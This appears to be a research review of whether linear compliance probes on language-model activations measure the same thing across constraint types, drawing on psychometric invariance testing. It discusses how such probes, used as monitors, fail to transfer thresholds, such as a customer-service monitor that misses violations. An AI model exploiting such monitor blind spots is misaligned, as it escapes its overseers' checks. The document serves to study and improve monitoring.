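# Testing whether compliance probes measure the same thing across constraint types

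## What a compliance probe is and what it could be measuring

A compliance probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for whether the model is following an instruction, or is about to. Researchers mostly train these probes on instructions where a program can check compliance, such as including certain words, keeping to a length limit, or answering in JSON (a structured data format). They hope the probes will also work on other types of instruction, but a probe that does well on the type it was trained on often does badly on another.

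Even when a probe separates good from bad responses on two types of instruction, a score of 1.5 on a keyword rule may mean something different from a 1.5 on a length limit or a request for a formal tone. People who design tests for humans have long had the same worry about questionnaires used in different populations. They want a score to mean the same thing in each population, a property called measurement invariance, and they test for it with methods from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological and educational measurement. For probes, the constraint type (a class of instruction with one kind of demand, such as "include these keywords") corresponds to the population.

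### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from that list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. This running list is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model used in several of the studies below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

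A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and one token position and computes

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the weights that make the known labels most probable. With y = 1 for "complied" and y = 0 for "violated", training minimises

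−(1/N) Σ [ y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)) ] + α‖w‖²

over the N training cases. This is the form in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), where the label was whether a sentence is grammatical. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. A cruder estimator, difference of means, sets w to the average activations of the compliant cases minus the average of the violating ones.

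Either way, w is a direction in activation space, and s grows as a case lies further along it. Building a probe requires choosing the estimator, the layer, and which tokens to read. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, paired each of two estimators with each of three ways of combining tokens (taking the last one, averaging them, or learning how to weight them) for deception, high-stakes awareness and sycophancy. The best layer and the best way of combining tokens depended on the behaviour and the data. So a model can have many different compliance probes, and two of them can disagree.

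### Where the labels come from

Every probe needs labelled cases, which come from a verifier, a program or judge that decides from the text alone whether a response met the constraint. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a typical prompt in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, where the user asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well. The verifier for this length constraint has two settings, the relation "at least" and the number 400, and it counts the words in the response. It would label a sensible 371-word post about regular bedtimes "violated" and pass a rambling post of 412 words.

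That prompt comes from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that code can check. Because the labels are easy to produce and almost never disputed, IFEval and similar benchmarks have become the natural source of data for compliance probes. But Dong and colleagues report that GPT-5 reaches 95.9% accuracy on IFEval, which leaves about 22 failed prompts, far too few to train a classifier on. Work on probes therefore tends to use smaller models or prompts designed to provoke failure.

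### What AUROC does and does not measure

The most common summary of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen compliant response scores higher than a randomly chosen violating one. For example, if a probe gives three compliant responses scores of 2.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and two violating responses scores of 0.5 and −1.0, the compliant response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

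Only the order of the scores enters this calculation. AUROC is a statement about ordering and not a classification rate, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truthfulness, points out. Add 10 to all five scores and the AUROC stays at 0.83. Now suppose the original five scores belong to a keyword rule and the shifted five to a length limit. The probe has the same respectable AUROC on both types, yet a cut-off at zero, which catches one of the two keyword violations, lets every length violation through. High AUROC within each constraint type is thus compatible with scores that nobody can compare across types. (Some studies report balanced accuracy instead, the average of the hit rates on compliant and on violating cases. It does depend on a cut-off, and chance is again 0.5.)

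### Three things that go by the name of compliance

"Compliance" refers to at least three different properties in this literature, and a probe that measures one does not necessarily measure the others.

| Property | Token position | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: will the model comply? | Last token of the prompt, before any output | Verifier's verdict on the response the model goes on to write |
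| Recognition: does this text meet the constraint? | Tokens of the response, or the marker that ends it | Verifier's verdict or an existing label for that text, whoever wrote it |
| Commitment: has the model settled on complying? | Last token of the prompt | Verifier's verdict on the model's own response, where the model could comply but faces a rival demand |

Dong and colleagues built a forecast probe by training a logistic regression on activations at the last input token of 200 prompts that a model went on to follow and 200 that it did not. When they tested it on 1,200 other prompts, the AUROC was about 0.76 for both models they tried, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asking the models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 9 gave 0.55 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. But self-report beat the best probe in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), where the task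 was to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The model's own answer to a question about which ingredients it would use was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best probe and 77.4% for guessing from base rates.

We know less about what forecast probes measure than about how accurate they are. The most likely candidate is difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict a model's success before it starts writing, and that the signal reflects difficulty for the model, which differs from difficulty for humans. A model that counts badly will miss a request for "around 450 words" however strongly it is disposed to comply, and a good forecast probe should give that prompt a low score. The study's probes were also sensitive to token position and worked less well when models reasoned at length before answering, which would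 make sense if the outcome depends partly on that reasoning.

Recognition means identifying whether finished text meets a constraint. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) covered nine tasks, from character counts and JSON to sentiment and formality. They fed the models under study a fixed set of responses drawn from four language models and existing corpora. They labeled the responses with string-length checks, pattern matching and a JSON parser, or, for tasks like sentiment, used the source dataset's labels. So that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting broken prose, they created fluent violations by swapping in responses that were correct for a different option of the same task. For example, a good 20-word sentence served as a violation of a 5-word limit.

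Probe accuracy stayed near 0.5 at the tokens between the prompt and the response, rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 within the response, and peaked at the marker that ends it. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor constraints as they write and do little planning beforehand. The rise is real, but the flat start is weak evidence about planning. The model did not choose these responses, so its activations before the response cannot contain information about which text the experimenters will attach. Because compliant and violating texts appear in equal numbers, accuracy at that point should be near chance whether or not the model plans. The forecast probe of Dong and colleagues reads much the same place in the prompt and does find a signal, because its labels depend on what the model itself goes on to write.

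Commitment is the hardest of the three to isolate, since it shares its token position and its label with forecasting. An experiment that isolates it has to hold ability fixed. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using 41 pairs of incompatible constraints. For example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) might require JSON while the user asks for plain prose. Given either constraint alone, all eight models met it at least 94% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the rate of following the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. Since the models could meet either constraint, the outcome shows which one took priority.

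On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe at the last prompt token predicted which instruction would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. An identity baseline, a classifier with no access to activations, reached 0.80 from prompt metadata: the pair of constraints, the style of wording, and which instruction was in which slot. The activations therefore add 17 points. The baseline is high because some constraints nearly always win, so a probe that only detected the constraint type would look like a good compliance probe. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) had earlier run a similar experiment on 120,000 conflict prompts, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five, and predicted the outcome with an area under the curve above 0.89.

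Even predictions this accurate don't show that a probe measures commitment. If a direction in the activations carries the model's decision, pushing the activations along it (steering) should change the decision. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried this on four of the conflicts. Adding the average of four probe directions, one from each conflict, raised the rate of following the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 0.156. Three standard ways of fitting the probe also all gave accurate probes, but their directions had little in common (average cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30, where 1 means the same direction). An accurate probe may therefore be measuring a by-product of the decision. The steering result comes from only one model, and steering had no effect in two of the eight test conditions.

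A model can also represent that a constraint applies without acting on it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied unstated constraints, such as the need to bring the car when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Probes detected whether such a constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by 6.4, multiplying the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed the log-odds by only −0.07. A probe trained on this signal would detect whether a constraint applies, and someone could easily mistake it for a compliance probe.

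### What it means for a score to measure the same thing

In psychology, a construct is the property that a score is meant to measure. Extraversion is one, and so is each of the three kinds of compliance above. Constructs can't be observed directly, so statistical models represent them as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help produce the observed scores. A group is any set of cases whose scores someone wants to compare with those of another set.

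Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, illustrate invariance with a personality test given in Boston and in San Francisco. Take two equally extraverted people, one from each city, and the item "I feel comfortable around people". If the test is invariant, both have the same chance of giving each possible answer. If Bostonians agree less readily at the same level of extraversion, the test partly measures where people live. In general form, a score x is measurement invariant when

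F(x | construct, group) = F(x | construct)

where F is the distribution function, the probability of a score no higher than x. Once we know a case's standing on the construct, learning its group should tell us nothing more about its score.

A probe is invariant across constraint types if cases with equal compliance have the same distribution of probe scores, whether the constraint is a keyword rule or a length limit. Average scores can still differ between types, and they should, because Purpura and colleagues (2026) found in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that compliance varies significantly with constraint type. Evidence against invariance would be a difference in scores between constraint types among cases of equal compliance. Such cases are hard to find because the verifier's yes or no measures compliance only coarsely. A 399-word post and a 40-word post both violate a 400-word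 minimum, and it is not obvious which is as compliant as a reply that omits one of five required keywords.

The definition also assumes that every group has the construct, which may not be true. Sühr and colleagues gave language models of the GPT-4 generation questionnaires written for humans, and the models tended to agree both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers did not show the five-factor pattern that such questionnaires show in people, but they still produced scores. A keyword probe will likewise return a number for a tone request, whether or not keyword and tone compliance share an underlying property.

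Psychometricians distinguish several levels of invariance, which they define over indicators. Indicators are observed scores that they treat as reflecting one construct (here, the scores of several probes). Configural invariance means that the same indicators load on the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires that a given change in the construct changes each indicator by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance further requires each indicator to have the same intercept in every group, so that cases equal on the construct have equal expected scores. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a lack of invariance in a single item, where cases matched on the construct respond differently depending on their group.

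### Why a monitor needs this property

The constraints with good labels are a narrow sample of the ones people care about. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) divides constraints into hard ones, such as length and format, which code can verify, and soft ones, such as style and coherence, which it used a language model to judge. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose formatting, wording and style constraints because these can be checked deterministically, and they leave open whether their findings extend to semantic or safety-critical conflicts. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new checkable constraints and found that most models overfit the small familiar set and generalised poorly to the new ones. A probe trained on the familiar set may therefore learn what compliance looks like on well-practised constraints, which may not be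 representative of others.

A compliance probe is most attractive where no verifier exists. Suppose a company trains one on word limits and keywords, sets an alarm for scores below zero, and then uses it to monitor a customer-service model under the instruction "do not pressure anyone into keeping a subscription". If scores for that kind of instruction are two points higher at the same level of compliance, the alarm will miss violations as serious as those it would catch on a word limit. Labelled cases would soon reveal such a shift for word limits, but the company has no labels for the subscription rule and could easily mistake the lack of alarms for compliance.

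## What transfer tests of compliance probes have found

A transfer test checks a probe under the same conditions as the one monitoring the subscription rule, except that the constraints have labels. Researchers train the probe on some constraint types, use it to score cases of a type left out of training, and compare the scores with the verifier's labels. A high AUROC on the held-out type shows that the probe still ranks cases well, but doesn't show whether zero is still the right cutoff between compliant and non-compliant cases.

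### The first test on unseen constraint types

Later work builds on an experiment by Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*. They combined five instruction types from IFEval, including requiring a keyword and forbidding one, with the same 100 tasks, so differences between types could not come from the subject matter. The four models they tested are now old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Heo and colleagues trained a forecast probe on the activations just before the first token of the response.

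The AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the four models on new tasks with familiar instruction types. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 when Heo and colleagues held out an instruction type instead. They repeated the experiment on a wider set of instructions (25 types by the paper's main description, 23 in its appendix) and again concluded that the direction generalises to new tasks but not to new instruction types.

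Those figures are averages, and the results for single types vary more. Some held-out types reached about 0.68 and others fell to 0.41, which would mean that violating responses tended to score higher than compliant ones. How seriously to take such numbers depends on sample size. With m compliant and n violating cases, an uninformative probe has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

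Each type supplies at most 100 prompts. If a model complies on 50 of them, the standard error is 0.058, and if it complies on 90, the standard error is 0.097. A result of 0.41 is compatible with chance. A result of 0.68 is up to three standard errors above chance, so it is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also one of the best results among many combinations of model and type. There may be some transfer between particular types that does not show in the averages.

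Heo and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations while the models answered. The share of instructions the models followed rose by two to six percentage points, more than with random directions, and response quality did not fall. The direction therefore has some effect on behaviour, but most failures remained.

To find out what the direction represents, they compared it with the changes in activations produced by rewording a prompt, varying the task's familiarity, and varying the instruction's difficulty. It aligned most closely with the changes from rewording. This is surprising if one expects a forecast probe to track difficulty, but the result rests on 20 prompts of one instruction type and on two models. A good forecast has to reflect wording if some wordings make a model more likely to comply; otherwise, the probe is picking up a nuisance, meaning an attribute other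 than compliance that its score happens to track.

### What the constraint type alone predicts

A simpler explanation for good results on new tasks and chance results on new types could be that the probe detects only the constraint type, if the model follows some types more often than others. Suppose there are equal numbers of type A and type B prompts, and the model complies with 90% of the A prompts and 10% of the B prompts. Every A prompt gets a score of 1 and every B prompt a score of 0, without using any activations. Among pairs of one compliant and one violating case, 81% combine a compliant A with a violating B, which the scores rank correctly. Another 1% are ranked incorrectly, and the remaining 18% are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

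A probe that detects only which instruction is in the prompt would score very well on this test. Its score would drop to about 0.5 on a held-out type, because every test case would then contain the same instruction.

Heo and colleagues list success rates for each instruction type, from which this identity baseline can be calculated for their models. Scoring each prompt by the success rate of its type gives AUROCs of about 0.81, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.91 on the four models. The probes scored slightly lower on every model, at 0.77, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.88. This comparison holds only if the published AUROCs pool the five types, which the paper does not state. If they are averages of AUROCs computed within each type, the identity baseline is 0.5 and the probes are well above it. Without knowing which method was used, we cannot conclude from the results on unseen tasks that the probes found anything beyond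 the constraint type.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured the identity baseline for their probes of system-user conflicts. The probes beat it by 17 points on Llama-3.1-8B (0.97 against 0.80), 20 points on Qwen2.5-7B (0.951 against 0.750), and 16 points on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model (0.930 against 0.770). When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, so the probes were not just memorising cases.

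Even this baseline may be too low. Suppose the model follows a request for JSON over a request for plain prose, whether the JSON request is in the system prompt or the user's message. Anyone who knows the pair of constraints and which one is in which slot can then predict every outcome. The logistic classifier behind the baseline can't, because it adds one fixed amount for each pair and another for slot order, and the slot-order amount is the same for all 41 pairs. A classifier with a separate slot term for each pair could only do better, so 17 points is best read as an upper limit on what the activations add.

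Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b by training a probe on conflicts from one category of constraint, such as formatting or tone, and testing it on another. Because the test constraints were absent from its training data, the probe could not rely on constraint identity.

| Model | Probe trained on all conflicts | Trained and tested within one category (mean) | Tested on another category (mean) | Range across pairs of categories |
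|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.951 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.39–0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.930 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.67 |

On average, probes trained on a single category do not transfer to other categories on Qwen2.5-7B, and they transfer slightly on gpt-oss-20b. But these probes scored only 0.68 or 0.65 within their own category, so the drop should be measured from there. Sample size may explain the low scores. The study's most accurate type of probe has to estimate how every activation varies with every other, and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token. If each category contributed its share of about 5,000 balanced cases, it had fewer than a thousand, which is too few to estimate this well. Probes this weak within their own category are not a strong test of whether a common signal exists.

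### Specialist probes and pooled probes

Rocchetti and Ferrara studied recognition, using finished responses to nine tasks in three models. They compared specialist probes, each trained on a single task, with a pooled probe trained on all nine. They reasoned that if one compliance signal served every task, the pooled probe should do about as well as the specialists.

| Model | Mean accuracy of the nine specialists | Pooled probe |
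|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The pooled probe scores four to eight points lower, which Rocchetti and Ferrara count as evidence against a universal mechanism. On Llama, the pooled probe does better than the average topic specialist (0.69) and about as well as the average sentiment specialist (0.71).

These numbers average over every kind of classifier, every layer and all three token positions, with standard deviations of up to 0.24. At one of those positions, before the response begins, the specialists and the pooled probe both have an accuracy of about 0.5. Including it makes the pooled probe's disadvantage look smaller than it is at the positions where probes work. If the three positions have equal weight, excluding that one makes each gap 50% larger, or roughly 7, 10 and 12 points. Rocchetti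 and Ferrara also report that, in all three models, the pooled probe performs worse at its best layer than the specialists do at theirs.

The harder problem is that the comparison is weak evidence about whether the tasks share a signal, whichever way it turns out. Llama has 4,096 activations per token, so even if nine tasks used unrelated directions, a single linear probe could add those directions together and still do quite well on every task. Conversely, all nine tasks might share a direction but have different zero points. The pooled probe, with one cut-off for all of them, would then lose accuracy even though it ordered the cases within each task perfectly. Testing a probe on a task left out of its training is a more direct test of whether the signal is shared.

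Rocchetti and Ferrara also applied each specialist to the data of the other eight tasks. Transfer was mostly weak, and they attribute the exceptions to shared skills. One exception is Llama's topic probe, which reached accuracies of 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on leaving out a given word. A response complies with a topic request when it matches the topic named in the prompt, but it complies with an exclusion request when it leaves out the word named in the prompt. A probe that only detected a match between prompt and response should therefore score below 0.5 on exclusion. The topic probe's higher accuracy is some evidence that it detects something closer to compliance itself, unless a quirk in how the examples were made separates the two classes.

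They also tested sharing by erasing information. Their procedure fits a linear classifier for one task, removes its direction from the activations, fits another classifier to what is left, and repeats this until accuracy falls below 0.55. Together, the removed directions form the subspace that holds the task's linearly readable information. They then removed one task's subspace from the activations of another task and measured the damage to that task's own probe as

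(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.5, meaning the probe lost half its advantage over guessing. Most pairs of tasks showed little damage, and often only one task in the pair was affected. On Llama, the topic probe depended on the information used for sentiment and word exclusion. Removing the pooled probe's subspace barely affected most specialist probes.

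This fits their conclusion, but it would also happen for other reasons. Probes for tasks such as character counts and JSON exceeded 0.9 accuracy in the first layers, while those for sentiment, topic and formality peaked in later ones. Each task's best probe may therefore come from a different layer, and Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that applying a subspace from one layer to the activations of another may introduce noise. Removing a subspace that doesn't fit the layer does little damage even when two tasks share a signal. The procedure also removes as many directions as each task needs, so removing the subspace of a task with widely spread information affects other tasks more than removing theirs affects it. This alone produces one-way damage. And a specialist probe that can use both a common signal and task-specific cues may still work after the common signal is removed.

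Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested whether the subspaces have to do with constraints at all. They gave the models openings such as "What a beautiful", with no instruction, and measured how large the activations were within each task's subspace. On Llama, they were close to zero for nearly every task except topic and toxicity, as expected if the subspaces are specific to following constraints. On Qwen, the unconstrained text often produced larger values than the constrained text, so its probes appear to track general features of language. Llama also had the best pooled probe, and Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the two findings are related. But they tested three models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so size could account for both. The unconstrained prompts also lacked the chat template, the markup that sets off a user's message, which may explain part of the contrast.

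Every prompt in the JSON task asks for JSON, and the verifier labels each response by whether it parses. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting malformed JSON, regardless of what the prompt asked for. Such a probe recognises a property of the text, so there is no reason to expect it to detect compliance with constraints on tone or word count.

The experiments support the claim that a probe trained on one of these tasks usually can't replace a probe trained on another, with exceptions that depend on the model. How the tasks group also varies by model. When Rocchetti and Ferrara clustered them by the similarity of their subspaces, the structural tasks (JSON, character count and word count) formed a group in Gemma and Qwen but were separated from one another in Llama. "No universal mechanism" is a stronger claim. It would require showing that no common signal exists alongside the task-specific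 ones, and the topic probe's success on word exclusion is a reason to keep looking for one.

### Is there a signal before the response begins?

Heo and colleagues found AUROCs of up to 0.88 at roughly the same point in the prompt where accuracy in Rocchetti and Ferrara's study stayed near 0.5. The two results are compatible because the studies labelled different things. Heo and colleagues labelled the response each model wrote, so they tested whether a model's state predicts its own compliance. Rocchetti and Ferrara attached stored responses, which the model's state at the end of the prompt cannot predict. A model's state could therefore strongly predict its own compliance and still give accuracy near 0.5 in their test.

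The signal seems to carry a modest amount of information beyond the constraint type. One sign is that the probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues outperformed metadata. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* uses each ingredient's base rate as an identity baseline. Its probes at layer 8 did no better than this baseline, and its best probe, a small neural network at layer 24, beat it by about six points.

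The form of the signal can also depend on the model and its reasoning effort. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compared linear probes with small neural networks for predicting whether a model would succeed. The two did about equally well in most settings, but for GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and the neural network 0.76. If a linear probe fails to transfer to a reasoning model, the choice of probe may therefore be the reason.

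Forecast and recognition probes are also unlikely to be interchangeable within a single model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes at the end of the system prompt and tested them at later positions, and vice versa. Accuracy stayed between 0.47 and 0.53 on both Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, although probes trained and tested at the same position did well. If a transfer test changes both the token position and the constraint type, we therefore cannot tell which change made the probe fail.

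Good transfer by a probe that detects whether a constraint is present would not be evidence about compliance. In Li and colleagues' work on unstated constraints, the strength of such a probe's signal was only weakly related to the answer the model preferred. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B.

### One direction for each constraint, or one for all

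Another line of work never assumed a common direction. In 2024, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, computed a separate steering vector for each instruction. They took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained the instruction, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token:

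v = (1/N) Σ (x⁺ − x)

Here x⁺ is the activation with the instruction and x the activation without it. They did this for 12 format instructions and 19 languages, and used similar vectors for length limits and keywords. Adding the matching vector when the prompt contained no instruction raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30% in four models. When the prompt already contained the instruction, adding the vector noticeably raised compliance in two of the four models.

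These vectors mostly contain the content of the constraint. Stolfo and colleagues found that the JSON vector made an opening bracket and the word "json" more likely, and the German vector made "die" and "im" more likely. A vector like this has no obvious use for a different constraint. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, takes the same approach. It has five constraints that a program can check, such as writing in lowercase, and tests whether a direction learned from prompts with the instruction makes a model comply when the instruction is absent.

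Balp-Straffon and colleagues also started with separate directions, one for each of four conflicts, and averaged them to get the direction that steered Llama-3.1-8B well. The conflicts were between JSON and plain text, bulleted and numbered lists, past and present tense, and two opening words. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt at a rate of 0.132. At a steering strength of 5, the individual directions gave rates between 0.11 and 0.26, and the averaged direction gave 0.395. A single probe fitted to all four conflicts steered less well than the averaged direction, even though the two directions were similar. Balp-Straffon and colleagues explain that the conflicts with the largest differences in activations dominate a pooled fit, so the resulting direction has little effect on the others.

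Averaging the four conflicts' directions may not isolate a common signal. Each direction is a sum g + u, where g is common to all four and u is particular to the conflict. Averaging leaves g unchanged. If the four u's are unrelated and equally long, their average is half as long as any one of them, so the common part is twice as large relative to the rest as it is in a single direction.

But the average could also work if g were zero. It would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to each of the four conflict-specific directions and push all four conflicts at half strength, while a single direction would affect only its own conflict. The steering test can't separate these explanations because it used the same four conflicts that supplied the directions. Steering a fifth conflict with the average of the other four would separate them, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues name the full set of 41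 conflicts as a next step.

Steering results also depend on the verifier. At one setting the pooled direction appeared to raise the rate to 0.276, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, which is why the figures above count only genuine responses. In another case, the steered model wrote in the future tense when the system prompt asked for the present. The verifier recorded this as compliance because it checked only for signs of the past tense.

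### Larger models and written rules

The largest model in the tests described so far is gpt-oss-20b. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they used the larger ones only for basic detection and did most of their analysis on a Llama model with 1 billion. They study compliance with written regulations. A typical case pairs a rule, such as a duty to delete personal data within 90 days, with a scenario in which a company kept the data for 400 days. Their probe, which measures recognition of compliance, is a difference of means fit on as few as ten pairs of compliant and violating texts and read at the last token.

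When the probe was trained and tested within each of 20 regulatory domains, its mean AUROC was 0.952, but a direction fitted to the sentiment of movie reviews reached 0.914. Before the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues set a target of clearly beating the best such simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, and they did so in 11.

They then held out whole sources of data, using regulatory cases, professional-ethics questions and safety benchmarks. The mean AUROC on an unseen source was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes trained on that source. A classifier that only counted words also averaged 0.728. The probe did much better than word counts on the regulatory cases (0.783 against 0.523) and much worse on legal questions (0.549 against 0.865). When they held out an entire family, training only on safety data to predict regulatory compliance or the reverse, the AUROC was 0.55 in one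 direction and 0.48 in the other.

The probe's threshold transferred worse than its ordering of cases. When a threshold set for a 95% hit rate was carried from one domain to another, the false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. Sadhu and colleagues advise setting a new threshold for each domain, even where the probe's direction transfers. This is the most direct published sign that a compliance probe can order cases correctly in a new domain even though its scores have a different meaning there.

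Results were weaker on checkable instructions. On IFEval, the probe had an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.574 for a word-counting classifier and 0.530 for random directions put through the same layer selection. Using the probe to choose among several candidate responses from a model was still useful, since the chosen responses passed the verifier 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones.

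Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether the probe uses the rule, by refitting it on texts with the rule removed or replaced.

| Text given to the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

Removing the rule made no difference, and the same was true for four larger models of up to 8 billion parameters. The paper calls this "rule blindness". On their own, these results could be explained by the data. A company that keeps records for 400 days sounds like it is violating almost any privacy rule, so the probe may not have needed the rule.

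One test used 200 sets of four cases, each set pairing two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require deleting records within 90 days, and the other might require keeping them for at least 90 days. Deleting a record after 30 days then follows the first rule and breaks the second, while deleting it after 400 days does the opposite. Neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts whether a case complies, and a word-counting classifier scored exactly 0.500.

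On these cases, the existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Training new probes on the crossed cases helped a little. The best, a small neural network on Qwen3-8B, scored 0.670 and got all four cases of a set right 11% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Commercial-style guard models, which are separate classifiers for screening text, did no better than the existing probes. An 8-billion-parameter language model that had to answer in a single token scored 0.507. On a sample of 40 sets, the same model scored 0.849 and got 74.4% of the sets right when it could reason step by step first.

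## Designing the study: cases, indicators, groups and labels

A probe may lose accuracy on a new constraint type because the signal is absent, weaker, or the same but with a different zero point. One probe's accuracy isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Psychometric tests can distinguish them, but they require several scores for each response and groups that differ only in the constraint.

### The parts of a questionnaire and their counterparts

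The parts of the personality test from Boston and San Francisco correspond to those of a probe study as follows:

| Personality test | Probe study |
|---|---|
| A person | One response by a language model, with its prompt and activations |
| The person's city | The constraint type in the prompt |
| An item | One probe |
| The answer to that item | The probe's score |
| Extraversion | One kind of compliance: forecast, recognition or commitment |

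All responses come from the same language model, since a probe's weights have no meaning for another model's activations. The usual statistical model says that response i gets the following score on probe j:

x_ij = τ_j + λ_j η_i + ε_ij

η_i is how compliant the response is. The loading λ_j is how many points the score rises for each one-unit rise in compliance, and the intercept τ_j is the expected score when η is zero. The error ε_ij includes everything else that affects the score. Metric invariance means that each λ_j is the same for every constraint type, and scalar invariance means that each τ_j is also the same. The subscription monitor that scored two points too high at every level of compliance had a shifted τ.

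### Why one probe is not enough

Researchers can't observe η, so they have to infer the loadings from how the scores vary together. If η has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, probe j has variance λ_j² + θ_j, where θ_j is the variance of its error, and probes j and k have covariance λ_jλ_k. With a single probe, the model has two unknowns and only one variance to fit, so no data could count against it. For example, a variance of 4 fits a loading of 1.9 and an error variance of 0.39, where the score is nearly all compliance, but it fits a loading of 0.1 and an error variance of 3.99 equally well, where the score is nearly all error.

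With p probes there are p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances and 2p unknowns. Three probes give six of each, so the model can usually fit perfectly whether or not it is true. Four give ten numbers for eight unknowns, and now the model can fail. It implies, for instance, that

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

where c is a covariance, because all three products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Suppose probes 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.8, so do probes 3 and 4, and every other pair has 0.2. The products are then 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04, and one common factor cannot explain the scores. (Three probes are enough to compare loadings between types, but not to check that there is a single factor within each type.)

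The verifier's yes or no is too coarse to take the place of η.

### Where to get several probes

| Source of the probes | What the design assumes | What else the probes could have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different layers or token positions | The same kind of compliance is readable at each place | Any feature that persists through the network |
| Different training types | Compliance with different constraints leaves a common trace | Features that the training sets happen to share, such as fluency |
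| Different fitting methods | Each method recovers the same property from the same cases | Quirks of the one training sample |

Layers are the easiest source of indicators but a poor one, because neighbouring layers contain much the same numbers. Token positions also overlap. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, joined the activations at three positions into 10,752 numbers and found that 128 combinations of them kept 52.7% of the variance. Positions that are far apart can differ too much, because they can mix forecast probes with recognition probes.

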